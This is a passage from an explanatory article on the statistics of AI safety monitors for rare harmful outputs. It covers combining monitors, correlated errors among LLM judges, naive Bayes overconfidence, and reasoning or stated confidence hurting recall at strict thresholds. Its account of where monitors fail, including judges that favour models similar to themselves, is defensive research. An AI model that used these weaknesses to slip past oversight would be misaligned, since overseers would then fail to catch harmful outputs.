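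This condition is hard for an independent second monitor to meet because the first has already caught most of the harmful outputs. If the first monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it leaves 10% of the harmful outputs and 99% of the harmless ones unflagged. The second monitor's flags then need a likelihood ratio of at least 891, compared with 90 for the first, to avoid lowering precision. Adding another monitor of the same quality always reduces precision.

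Combining monitors with "or" makes more sense when they look for different things. Böttcher and colleagues give the example of combining a test for influenza A with one for influenza B. Suppose 50 of the 100 harmful outputs are dangerous recipes and the other 50 are threats, and each monitor catches 90% of one kind but flags 1% of everything else. Using both monitors instead of one nearly doubles recall, from 45.5% to 90.1%, and leaves precision at about 0.45%.

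With "and", the new attribute removes flags instead of adding them. If it keeps a share a of the true flags and a share b of the false ones, the odds that a flag is true change from T/F to

(a·T) / (b·F)

Precision therefore rises whenever a is greater than b, that is, when the attribute fires on a larger share of the flagged harmful outputs than of the flagged harmless ones. The operator has to measure both shares on flagged outputs, because an attribute that works well on ordinary traffic may be useless there if it also fires on the harmless outputs that the first monitor flagged. Combining the monitor and the attribute with "and" also reduces recall to a times its previous value.

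A rule for improving precision can differ greatly from a rule for improving accuracy. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studies *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that a monitor leaves alone. The monitor in question looks for leaks of one customer's private data into another customer's response. It runs a request twice, changing the private data in between, and blocks if any of the parts of the response that it compares, called channels, differ. A leak appears in channel j with probability p_j, and channel j varies for harmless reasons with probability q_j. If P is the probability that a leak appears in one of the channels already compared, adding channel j raises balanced accuracy exactly when

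p_j·(1 − q_j) / q_j > P

This theorem assumes that each leak appears in one channel and that harmless variation in different channels is independent. The condition requires the new channel to add more to recall than to the false-positive rate, which means the added flags need a likelihood ratio above 1. To raise precision, the added flags need a higher likelihood ratio than the existing flags.

The two conditions differ widely when harm is rare. Suppose a monitor compares channels that carry half of all leaks, and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Adding a channel that carries another 30% of leaks and varies harmlessly 1% of the time easily passes Xu's test, since 0.3 × 0.99/0.01 is 29.7 and P is 0.5. Balanced accuracy rises from about 75% to about 90%. But if leaks occur at the rate in the running example, precision falls from 4.8% to 0.7%, because the added flags have a likelihood ratio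 of about 30, compared with about 500 for the existing ones.

### When harm itself has several parts

The extra attributes discussed so far help identify which outputs belong to a fixed set of harmful ones. Attributes can also be part of the definition of harm, and adding attributes to the definition makes high precision harder to achieve.

Suppose a company counts an output as harmful if it gives instructions for making a poison, and later decides to count only instructions that would work. If one in ten of those outputs has working instructions, the number of harmful outputs in the running example falls from 100 to 10, and the base rate falls to 1 in 100,000. A flag now needs a likelihood ratio of 99,999 to reach 50% precision, instead of 9,999. Adding another requirement that only one in ten of the remaining outputs meets would raise the required ratio about tenfold again.

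If the company keeps its old monitor, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor raises the same 10,089 flags as before. Only 9 of them are now correct, so precision falls from 0.9% to 0.09%.

The more precise a monitor was under the old definition, the stronger the attribute it needs to regain that precision under the new one. Suppose it raised 80 true flags and 80 false ones under the old definition. Under the new one, 72 of the true flags become false, leaving 8 true and 152 false. To return to 50% precision, the company needs an attribute that distinguishes working instructions from the rest with a likelihood ratio of 19. The 72 newly false flags will probably be the hardest to remove, because they meet every requirement except the new one.

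Adding a requirement lowers the base rate less if most cases that meet the existing requirements also meet the new one. For example, if nine in ten of the instructions would work, requiring that they work lowers the base rate by only a tenth. But a requirement that most cases already meet also adds little to the definition.

A narrower definition may still be right, since flagging recipes that can't work may be pointless. But two precision figures are comparable only if they use the same definition. A company could raise its reported precision without removing any flags, just by counting recipes that don't work as harmful.

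### Too many attributes for too few examples

The gains from adding attributes also depend on knowing each attribute's likelihood ratio. Good shows that when the ratios are known, one expects to gain from new evidence, because the expected weight of evidence in favor of the truth is never negative. But developers have to estimate the ratios from labelled examples, and harmful examples are scarce. Labelling all million outputs in the running example would yield only 100 harmful ones.

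Hughes (1968) calculated in *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers* that, with a fixed number of training examples, accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of measurements grows. The post *hughes phenomenon* on the pattern-recognition site 37steps describes a flaw in his explanation. Hughes averaged over many possible classification problems, but the problems he assumed for a larger number of measurements weren't extensions of those for a smaller number. His curves therefore don't show what happens when someone adds a measurement to an existing problem. The post stresses that the peak in accuracy is real and that people have observed it many times.

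In *A Problem of Dimensionality*, Trunk (1979) constructed a problem in which the probability of error approaches zero as attributes are added, provided that their means are known. If the means have to be estimated, the probability of error approaches one-half, which is no better than guessing. 37steps' *trunks example* explains that the attributes are independent and normally distributed, but each is weaker than the last. Eventually the error in estimating a new attribute's mean outweighs the information the attribute adds.

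The site also compared three classifiers on this problem, with 25 training examples per class. All three eventually got worse as attributes were added. The simplest, which compares an item only with each class's average, beat the two more flexible ones throughout. The flexible classifiers could pick up differences in spread and correlation that appeared in the small sample by chance.

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, study classification with many attributes and few examples. Tumor classification, for example, may involve thousands of genes and only tens of patients. The signal is the sum of the squared separations, but the error rate depends roughly on that sum divided by √p, where p is the number of attributes. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) explains that once all the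 useful attributes are included, the signal stops growing while the √p penalty keeps growing.

The effect on rare harm is severe. Suppose that a developer knows the average score of harmless outputs exactly, because examples are plentiful, but has to estimate the average of harmful ones from m examples. If the squared separations sum to S and the developer weights each attribute by its estimated separation, the combined separation is approximately

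S / √(S + p/m)

With unlimited examples this is √S, as in the square-root rule. The next table shows the precision the formula gives at 80% recall for the 22 attributes with d = 1, alone and with 1,000 useless ones added.

| Harmful training examples | 22 useful attributes | 22 useful and 1,000 useless |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 55% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 47% |

A classifier trained on ten harmful examples still performs fairly well if it uses only the useful attributes. Adding a thousand useless ones ruins its performance, because each gets a small random weight and together these weights add a lot of noise.

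Fan and Fan's remedy is to keep only the attributes whose averages differ clearly between the two classes in the training data. This recovers only part of the lost precision. Suppose the developer has ten harmful examples, keeps each attribute whose average is at least 2.5 standard errors higher for harmful outputs, and weights those attributes equally. About 16 useful attributes and 6 useless ones would pass, and precision would be about 1.7%. Knowing in advance which attributes matter would raise precision more than any selection from so few examples.

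*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a study first presented in 2025. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, which are thousands of numbers for each word or part of a word. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from a model, using 1 to 10 positive examples.

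Compared with training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, keeping the same positives and using many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the five best probes' average AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Their recall at a false-positive rate of 1% rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points. This is useful for monitoring rare harm, where harmless examples cost little to collect. The AUROC gain nearly disappeared with 50 to 150 positives, and there was no clear benefit on a different kind of data. On spam text messages, probes trained on 1 to 10 spam emails gained 0.012 in AUROC from the extra negatives but lost 3.1 percentage points of recall.

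Adding spam emails written by another language model also helped. Doubling the positives this way raised recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, perhaps because the probes began to learn the writing style of the model that produced the examples. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to one another.

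Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that success with it doesn't guarantee success with new and complex kinds of misbehavior. They removed the emails that the model itself misjudged and tested the probes on half-positive sets. A false-positive rate of 1% is low for such a test but far too high for the running example. Their results don't show whether a handful of positive examples is enough to train a probe that works at a false-positive rate a hundred times lower.

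## What if the attributes are correlated?

The gains from extra attributes depend on conditional independence, which real attributes seldom have. Two monitors that learned from similar examples will tend to give high scores to the same harmless outputs, such as a nurse's notes on overdoses or a murder scene in a novel. A second flag on such an output adds little to the first. When harm is rare, even a weak correlation can undo most of what the extra attributes promised. (The figures for the running example again come from arithmetic.)

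### A limit on separation

Suppose there are n attributes, each with separation d, and the scores of any two have correlation ρ among harmless outputs and the same correlation among harmful ones. When ρ is 0, the scores have no linear relation, and when ρ is 1, they rise and fall together exactly. We can picture each score as containing some noise of its own and some noise it shares with the others.

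Adding up the scores still puts the two means n·d apart. But the variance of the sum now includes a covariance of ρ for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of attributes:

variance = n + n(n − 1)ρ = n·(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Dividing the squared distance between the means by this variance gives

combined separation² = n·d² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ = 0, this reduces to the square-root rule. When ρ = 1, the squared separation is d², so n attributes give no more separation than one. For any ρ between 0 and 1, the squared separation approaches d²/ρ as n grows but never exceeds it, because adding attributes averages out the noise specific to each one but not the noise they share.

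A recall of 80% and a precision of 50% require a squared separation of about 21.3. If d = 1, the squared separation can't exceed 1/ρ, so no number of attributes can reach that target once the correlation ρ passes 0.047. The number of attributes needed rises steeply as ρ approaches that value, from 22 when the attributes are independent to 58 at a correlation of 0.03 and about 140 at 0.04.

| Correlation ρ | Separation of 22 attributes | Precision of 22 attributes at 80% recall | Precision limit with unlimited attributes |
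|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.69 | 57% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 4.26 | 21% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 3.28 | 1.1% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 2.66 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.04% | 0.05% |

A correlation of 0.1 between the attributes lowers the precision of the 22 attributes from 57% to 0.2%. This correlation is weak by most standards, since one attribute's score explains only 1% of the variance in another's.

The correlation that causes this problem, between two scores among harmless outputs, is easy to measure without labels. Since 99.99% of the outputs are harmless, it is almost the same as the correlation across all traffic.

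### Shared false flags

Yes-or-no flags have the same problem. If two monitors each have a false-positive rate of f, and their flags on harmless outputs have a correlation of φ, the share of harmless outputs that both flag is

f² + φ·f·(1 − f)

If the monitors' errors are independent, the probability of a shared false flag is only f². The second term is proportional to f, so a correlation as small as the false-positive rate roughly doubles the number of shared false flags. The table shows the effect for two monitors that each have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, assuming they still catch harmful outputs independently.

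| Correlation of flags on harmless outputs | Harmless outputs that both flag | Precision when both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.01 | about 200 | 29% |
| 0.1 | about 1,090 | 7% |
| 0.4 | about 4,060 | 2% |

If three such monitors are independent, requiring all three to flag an output gives a precision of 99%. But if 0.1% of harmless outputs trigger all three together, that adds 1,000 false flags to the 73 true ones, and precision falls to about 7%. This can happen even when the correlation between any two monitors' flags is only about 0.1.

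Requiring two flags would then give about the same precision and catch 97 harmful outputs instead of 73. The third flag, which raised precision a great deal under independence, now adds almost none, because nearly all harmless outputs that get two flags also get a third.

An operator could notice the correlation in live traffic. If the attributes were independent, all three monitors would flag about 74 of the million outputs, but here they flag about 1,073. The excess could also mean that harm is more common than expected, but reviewing 50 of those outputs would probably rule this out, since only three or four would be harmful.

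### Counting the same evidence twice

Naive Bayes adds up the weights of all the attributes as though each were independent evidence. For n attributes with d = 1, it computes the log-likelihood ratio as the sum of the scores minus n/2. If every pair of attributes has correlation ρ, the correct value is that result divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 22 attributes and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.1, so naive Bayes overstates the log-likelihood ratio by a factor of 3.1.

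Because naive Bayes makes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio 3.1 times too large, it raises the ratio to the power of 3.1. For example, an output with a true likelihood ratio of 90 has a 0.9% probability of being harmful, but naive Bayes estimates a ratio of about 1.1 million and a probability of 99%.

Suppose an operator flags every output that naive Bayes rates as at least 50% likely to be harmful. If the weights were correct, there would be at most 100 false flags. Instead there are about 7,200 false flags and 59 true ones, so precision is 0.8%.

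Double counting does more damage when harmful outputs are rare, because naive Bayes inflates the evidence but counts the base rate only once. If half the outputs were harmful, the prior log-odds would be zero, and multiplying the evidence by 3.1 would leave every output on the same side of 50%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the low prior odds should keep moderate evidence from looking conclusive, but the inflated evidence outweighs them.

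### Does the ranking survive?

A well-known defense of naive Bayes is that a classifier can get the probabilities badly wrong and still make the right decisions. In *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, Domingos and Pazzani (1997) give the example of a case with a 51% probability of belonging to a class. If naive Bayes reports 99%, it still picks the more probable class. They also consider two equally common classes and an attribute that appears twice. Naive Bayes then differs from the ideal decision only when the repeated attribute and the other one favor opposite classes with nearly equal strength. This works out to about a tenth of the possible combinations, if all are counted equally.

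They then compared naive Bayes with other learning programs on 28 data sets. It was more accurate than a leading decision-tree program on 19 of them and less accurate on 9, even though many of the data sets had strongly dependent attributes. The degree of dependence barely predicted how naive Bayes would compare with the other programs. *Idiot's Bayes* (Hand and Yu, 2001) reviews the evidence that naive Bayes can be highly effective despite its typically false assumption of independence, and the theoretical explanations for why.

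This defense is about accuracy, which is a poor guide when harm is rare. None of the 28 data sets resembles the running example. In the most lopsided one, on thyroid disease, the most common class made up 95% of cases, and naive Bayes was 97.5% accurate, compared with 99.1% for the decision tree. The theory also has a gap at low base rates. Domingos and Pazzani prove that naive Bayes can learn any class that requires several yes-or-no conditions to hold at once, except when the class is rarer than 1 in 2ⁿ, where n is the number of conditions. They call this exception very artificial, but a harm that occurs once in 10,000 outputs falls under it if its definition has 13 or fewer conditions.

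For example, suppose that an output is harmful exactly when it has two features, and each feature alone appears in 5% of harmless outputs. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent, so it estimates that 0.25% of harmless outputs have both. It therefore gives an output with both features only a 4% probability of harm, when the true probability is 100%. But it still ranks these outputs above all the others, so an operator who lowered the threshold to 4% would catch every harmful output with no false flags.

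So a stronger defense for a monitor is that it may rank outputs correctly even when its probabilities are wrong. This goes beyond what Domingos and Pazzani prove, but it holds exactly for the 22 equally correlated attributes. The naive log-likelihood ratio is always 3.1 times the true one, so the outputs stay in the same order, and the operator can use labelled data to move the threshold. Domingos and Pazzani tried a similar correction, adding to one class's score the constant that worked best on the training data. On a data set of mushrooms, this raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2%.

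Correlation makes the attributes worse at separating harmful outputs from harmless ones, and resetting the threshold doesn't fix that. If the operator using the 22 attributes flags only outputs whose true probability of harm is at least 50%, precision rises to about 67%, but the monitor catches only about 2 of the 100 harmful outputs.

The ranking itself goes wrong if some attributes overlap more than others. Suppose an operator has one excellent attribute with d = 4 and five identical copies of an independent, weaker attribute with d = 2. At 80% recall, the ideal classifier ignores four of the copies and reaches a precision of 36%. Naive Bayes counts all five, which gives the weaker attribute too much influence, and its precision is only 1.3%. The excellent attribute alone would have given 9%. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because harmless outputs that score high on the copied attribute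 rank above many harmful ones.

### When correlation helps

Correlation isn't always bad for precision. For two attributes with separations d₁ and d₂, the best linear combination has

combined separation² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρ·d₁·d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the second attribute has d₂ = 0, so it can't distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones. The formula then reduces to d₁²/(1 − ρ²), which is larger than d₁² whenever the two attributes are correlated.

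An attribute that is no evidence of harm by itself can still improve precision if it measures noise in another attribute. For example, a monitor might give higher scores to texts with a lot of medical vocabulary, whether or not they are harmful. If harmful and harmless outputs use medical words equally often, a count of those words is no evidence of harm, but the operator can use it to estimate how much of the monitor's score comes from vocabulary and subtract that part. If the monitor has a separation of d = 3 and its score has a correlation of 0.8 with the word count, the subtraction raises the separation to 5 and the precision at 80% recall from 0.5% to 83%. Naive Bayes would gain nothing from the word count, because the count's own likelihood ratio is always 1.

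A somewhat useful attribute can work the same way. If the monitor has d = 3 and the second attribute has d = 1, precision is 0.8% when the two are independent. At a correlation of one-third, the second attribute adds nothing, and precision falls to the monitor's own 0.5%. At a correlation of 0.8, the best combination gives the second attribute a negative weight, and precision rises to about 5%.

These gains depend on the correlation staying the same. If the link between medical vocabulary and the monitor's score disappeared after deployment, subtracting the word count would only add noise. The separation would fall to 2.3, below that of the monitor alone, and precision would be about 0.1%.

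Correlation between monitors is damaging when they wrongly flag the same harmless outputs, but it can help when they agree about harmful ones. Suppose three monitors each catch 90 of 100 harmful outputs. If all three miss the same ten, requiring all three flags still catches 90, compared with about 73 if their misses were independent.

### How correlated are language models' errors?

Many monitors are language models, and different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions on one leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions on another leaderboard, it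 happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies. The pattern was the same in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure is

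similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answer. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. If judgments of harm show the same bias, a monitor could miss more harmful outputs from a model similar to itself, which would lower recall.

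Results from multiple-choice questions don't carry over directly to monitors. A monitor gives one of two verdicts, so two monitors that are wrong about the same output always agree. The relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same outputs. Two studies from 2026 measure this for panels of language models acting as judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong, calculated the average correlation between judges' errors, and converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

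effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

This is the same factor that multiplies d² in the formula for correlated attributes, and it has the same kind of limit, 1/φ. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors probably come from ambiguous items, where the majority view is debatable. But ambiguity can't be the main cause, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Asking the judges to reason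 step by step made their errors more correlated.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two replies, using one general benchmark and one safety dataset. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. They also tested frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
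|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 judges | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues, 10 small open judges | General replies | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Same 10 judges | Safety | 0.27 | 2.95 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | General replies | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | Safety | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| 6 frontier and 5 small open judges | General replies | 0.19 | 3.83 |
| Same 11 judges | Safety | 0.25 | 3.11 |

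The three frontier models come from different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the general benchmark, but together they were equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent judges. Adjusting for how difficult each item was for the small models barely changed the correlation between the frontier models on that benchmark.

A panel with a high effective number isn't necessarily accurate. A judge that flipped a coin would make errors unrelated to the other judges' errors, so adding it would raise the effective number but make the panel's votes worse. On the general benchmark, the mixed panel had the highest effective number, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that more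 skilled monitors agree more with one another and that mixing model families brought no measurable gain in detection.

Neither panel study measured errors on ordinary harmless traffic at a low false-positive rate, so the correlation there could be higher or lower than the studies found. If two monitors, each with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, had a correlation of 0.56 on harmless outputs, they would both flag the same 5,600 or so harmless outputs. Precision would then be about 1.4%, compared with 45% if the monitors were independent.

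### Learning the weights

One remedy is to choose the attributes' weights with the correlations in mind. For normally distributed scores with the same correlations in both classes, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the lists of average scores for harmful and harmless outputs, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances within a class. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to attributes that repeat one another and can give negative weight to one that mostly measures noise. In the example with five copies, it would split one attribute's weight among them and recover the precision of 36% that naive Bayes lost.

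Learned weights can't help when all the attributes are equally strong and equally correlated, because equal weights are already the best ones. Real panels of language models seem to be close to this case. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and also tried a method that estimates each judge's error rates without knowing the correct answers. Across four datasets, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it would have if the judges were independent. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure of voting. For 98.4% of its legal questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When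 models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

### Modelling the attributes together

A classifier can also learn how attributes vary together instead of assuming they are independent. With 22 attributes, it would have to estimate 231 pairwise correlations in each class, which is manageable for harmless outputs but hard to do from a hundred harmful ones.

*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) addresses this problem for a system with far more attributes. The system converts a prompt and the model's reply into two long lists of numbers and classifies them together. A full table of covariances would have over 8 million entries, which Tint considered unstable without vast training data. The system therefore keeps only the covariances between matching positions in the two lists and treats everything else as independent. On a set of adversarial prompts, its F1 score was 0.934,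 compared with 0.871 for a rival that read only the prompts. Because the rival didn't read the replies, the comparison doesn't show how much the covariances contributed.

Modeling the strongest correlations first can be a mistake. Domingos and Pazzani improved naive Bayes by joining two attributes into one that records every combination of their values. They chose the pair either by how dependent the attributes were or by how much joining them improved accuracy on held-out training examples. On a chess problem, choosing by dependence raised accuracy from 86.8% to 90.3%, while choosing by accuracy raised it to 93.4%. In an artificial problem, joining the two most dependent attributes made the classifier worse, while joining the two least dependent ones improved it. For a monitor of rare harm, the equivalent would be to choose which attributes to join by the effect on false flags at the threshold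 in use.

Hossain and colleagues recommend labelling a small trusted set of examples to find judges' shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. They also warn that if a few judges share a weakness, the average correlation between judges can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. In tests on eight datasets of factual claims, their method for choosing a rule picked a plain majority every time.

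A small trusted set is less useful when harm is rare. The method used 100 labelled examples per dataset, and a random sample of that size would usually contain none of the 1-in-1,000 harmless outputs that trigger all three monitors in the earlier example. An operator would do better to label outputs that several monitors have flagged.

### Using different kinds of evidence

Adding an attribute that is independent of the existing ones increases the separation far more than adding another correlated one. The 22 attributes with a correlation of 0.1 have a squared separation of 7.1. One additional independent attribute with d = 1 raises this to 8.1, slightly more than another 16 correlated ones would. Three independent attributes would raise it more than any number of correlated ones.

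The limit of d²/ρ applies separately to each group of correlated attributes. If the groups are independent, their squared separations add. With ρ = 0.1 within each group and any number of attributes, precision at 80% recall is at most 0.8% with one group, 36% with two and 98% with three.

Using models from different companies doesn't seem to create such groups. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company, slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. All nine judges read the same text and answered the same question, so they had the same opportunities to be misled.

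A check that uses different evidence from the monitors has a better chance of making different errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels that judge factual claims without a source to check them against, and whose members tend to accept the same false claims. It sends the riskiest "accept" verdicts to a grounded verifier, which checks the claims against evidence. For harmful outputs, an equivalent check might run suspicious code in a sandbox or look at what the user did earlier. The operator still has to measure how often such a check wrongly flags the same harmless outputs as the monitors, because a penetration tester's code may look dangerous both when read and when run.

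## What do language model scores look like?

The calculations so far used smooth score distributions, usually bell curves. Scores from real language models are often much lumpier. Many are very close to 0 or 1, and some kinds of score take only a few different values. The shape of the distribution depends largely on the method used to get a score from the model.

### Ways to get a score

A common method is to ask a model whether a text is safe or unsafe and read off the probability of each answer. Before choosing its next token, a language model gives every possible token a number called a *logit*. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, compute the score from the logits of the two answers:

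score = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

The score's log-odds are therefore the difference between the two logits. A difference of 5 gives a score of 0.993 and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995, so very different amounts of evidence can all produce scores close to 1. This effect, called *saturation*, doesn't change the order of the outputs, so it doesn't change the ROC curve. But if a program rounds scores to three decimal places, everything above 0.9995 becomes 1.000, and no threshold can separate those outputs. Storing the log-odds avoids this problem.

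A second method is to have the model state its confidence as a number. A verdict plus a confidence from 1 to 10 gives at most 20 different scores. A scale of 0 to 100 allows more, but not many more if the model mostly picks round numbers such as 90 and 95. The operator has to flag either all or none of the outputs that share a score. Suppose the model in the running example reports 100% confidence that 30 of the harmful outputs and 0.2% of the harmless ones are unsafe. The strictest possible threshold then flags about 2,030 outputs, with a precision of 1.5%.

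A third method is to train a probe on the model's internal activations. A simple probe computes a weighted sum of thousands of activations, so two outputs rarely get the same score. The distribution of such sums often looks like a bell curve in the middle, but we can infer little from that about the far end, which matters most for precision.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, turn the question around. Their monitor, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in a text and measures how well a model can fill them in, first when told that the text is unsafe and then when told that it is safe. The score is

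log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

which is an estimate of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is a noisy estimate, because the monitor hides a random 15% of the words and averages over only three such samples.

The experiments described below didn't test probes, so their results may not apply to them.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Some monitors write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, tested how this affects their scores on two tasks. One was flagging unsafe text in four sets of prompts and five sets of replies. The other was flagging hallucinations, meaning answers that a source document doesn't support, in six sets of answers.

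The researchers tested five general models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1), all without further training. They also tested a Llama model fine-tuned on safety data that included written reasoning, and two Lynx models fine-tuned to detect hallucinations. They ran each model in two modes, with and without reasoning before the answer. In both modes, the score was the probability of the unsafe or unsupported verdict.

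Reasoning raised the fine-tuned safety classifier's accuracy from about 77% to 80.6%, but cut its recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. The table gives the safety results for this classifier and the five general models, including results for the average of the two modes' scores where available.

| Model | Accuracy: reasoning / none / both | Recall at 1% FPR: reasoning / none / both |
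|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% / about 77% / – | 13.8% / 40.0% / – |
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8% / 54.5% / 67.2% | 3.5% / 21.7% / 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7% / 80.0% / 79.0% | 29.5% / 31.8% / 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% / 78.6% / 79.2% | 21.7% / 33.5% / 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9% / 79.4% / 81.8% | 30.4% / 32.6% / 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% / 80.5% / 82.2% | 24.1% / 36.1% / 33.0% |

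Reasoning lowered recall at the strict threshold for every model in the table, but by very different amounts. The fine-tuned classifier's recall fell the most, while two of the general models lost only about two percentage points.

Reasoning seems to cause this by pushing scores to the extremes. When the fine-tuned classifier reasoned, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for texts it got wrong. Without reasoning, more of its scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and its scores for texts it got wrong were less extreme. A strict threshold can exclude a harmless text with a score of 0.7, but not one that scores as high as the clearest cases of harm.

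Reasoning can remove many false flags and still have this effect. In one comparison, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and introduced 63 new ones, leaving 453 false flags. If those 453 texts have scores near 1, an operator who needs a very low false-positive rate has to set the threshold above them, and so misses most of the harmful texts.

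The fine-tuned classifier's results on HarmBench, a set of replies to harmful requests, are an extreme case. At the default threshold of 0.5, with reasoning, it caught 89% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 44% of harmless ones. When limited to wrongly flagging 5% of harmless replies, it caught only 0.4% of harmful ones. Probably more than 5% of the harmless replies had scores at the very top, as high as or higher than nearly all the harmful ones.

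To see how confidence builds up, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and read the score. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. The average across false positives also rose steadily. Some of that rise is guaranteed, because a text counts as a false positive only if its final score is high. But this selection doesn't explain why the final scores were close to 1 instead of just above 0.5.

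Averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning worked best on hallucinations. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the two scores averaged. Reasoning helped here even at a strict threshold because the model made few false-positive errors to begin with. On the safety data, averaging kept most of the accuracy gained from reasoning, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate was about the same as without reasoning.

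The researchers also told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. With reasoning on, this raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false-positive rate. Answering without reasoning still gave better results overall.

### Stated confidence at strict thresholds

*Reasoning's Razor* also compared token probabilities with stated confidence, using QwQ-32B on the safety data. When the model did not reason, average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 30.6% using token probabilities and 10.0% using stated confidence. With reasoning, average recall fell to 16.8% using token probabilities and rose to 15.5% using stated confidence.

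Without reasoning, stated confidence caught nothing on five of the nine datasets, which the averages do not show. One of the five was a set of replies from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous and their harmful counterparts. Token probabilities caught 94.9% of the unsafe replies in that set.

Yet the two kinds of score ranked texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. The researchers attribute the failures to the model using only a few different values when it states its confidence. If more than 1% of harmless texts share the highest value, no threshold can flag any texts without exceeding a 1% limit on false positives.

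### Rewording the instructions

The wording of a monitor's instructions also affects its scores. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) measured this in seven models that can read images. The models classified images from one benchmark and image-question pairs from another, so the study concerns inputs, not a language model's outputs. Each of the 15 prompts asked, in different words, for an answer of U (unsafe) or S (safe).

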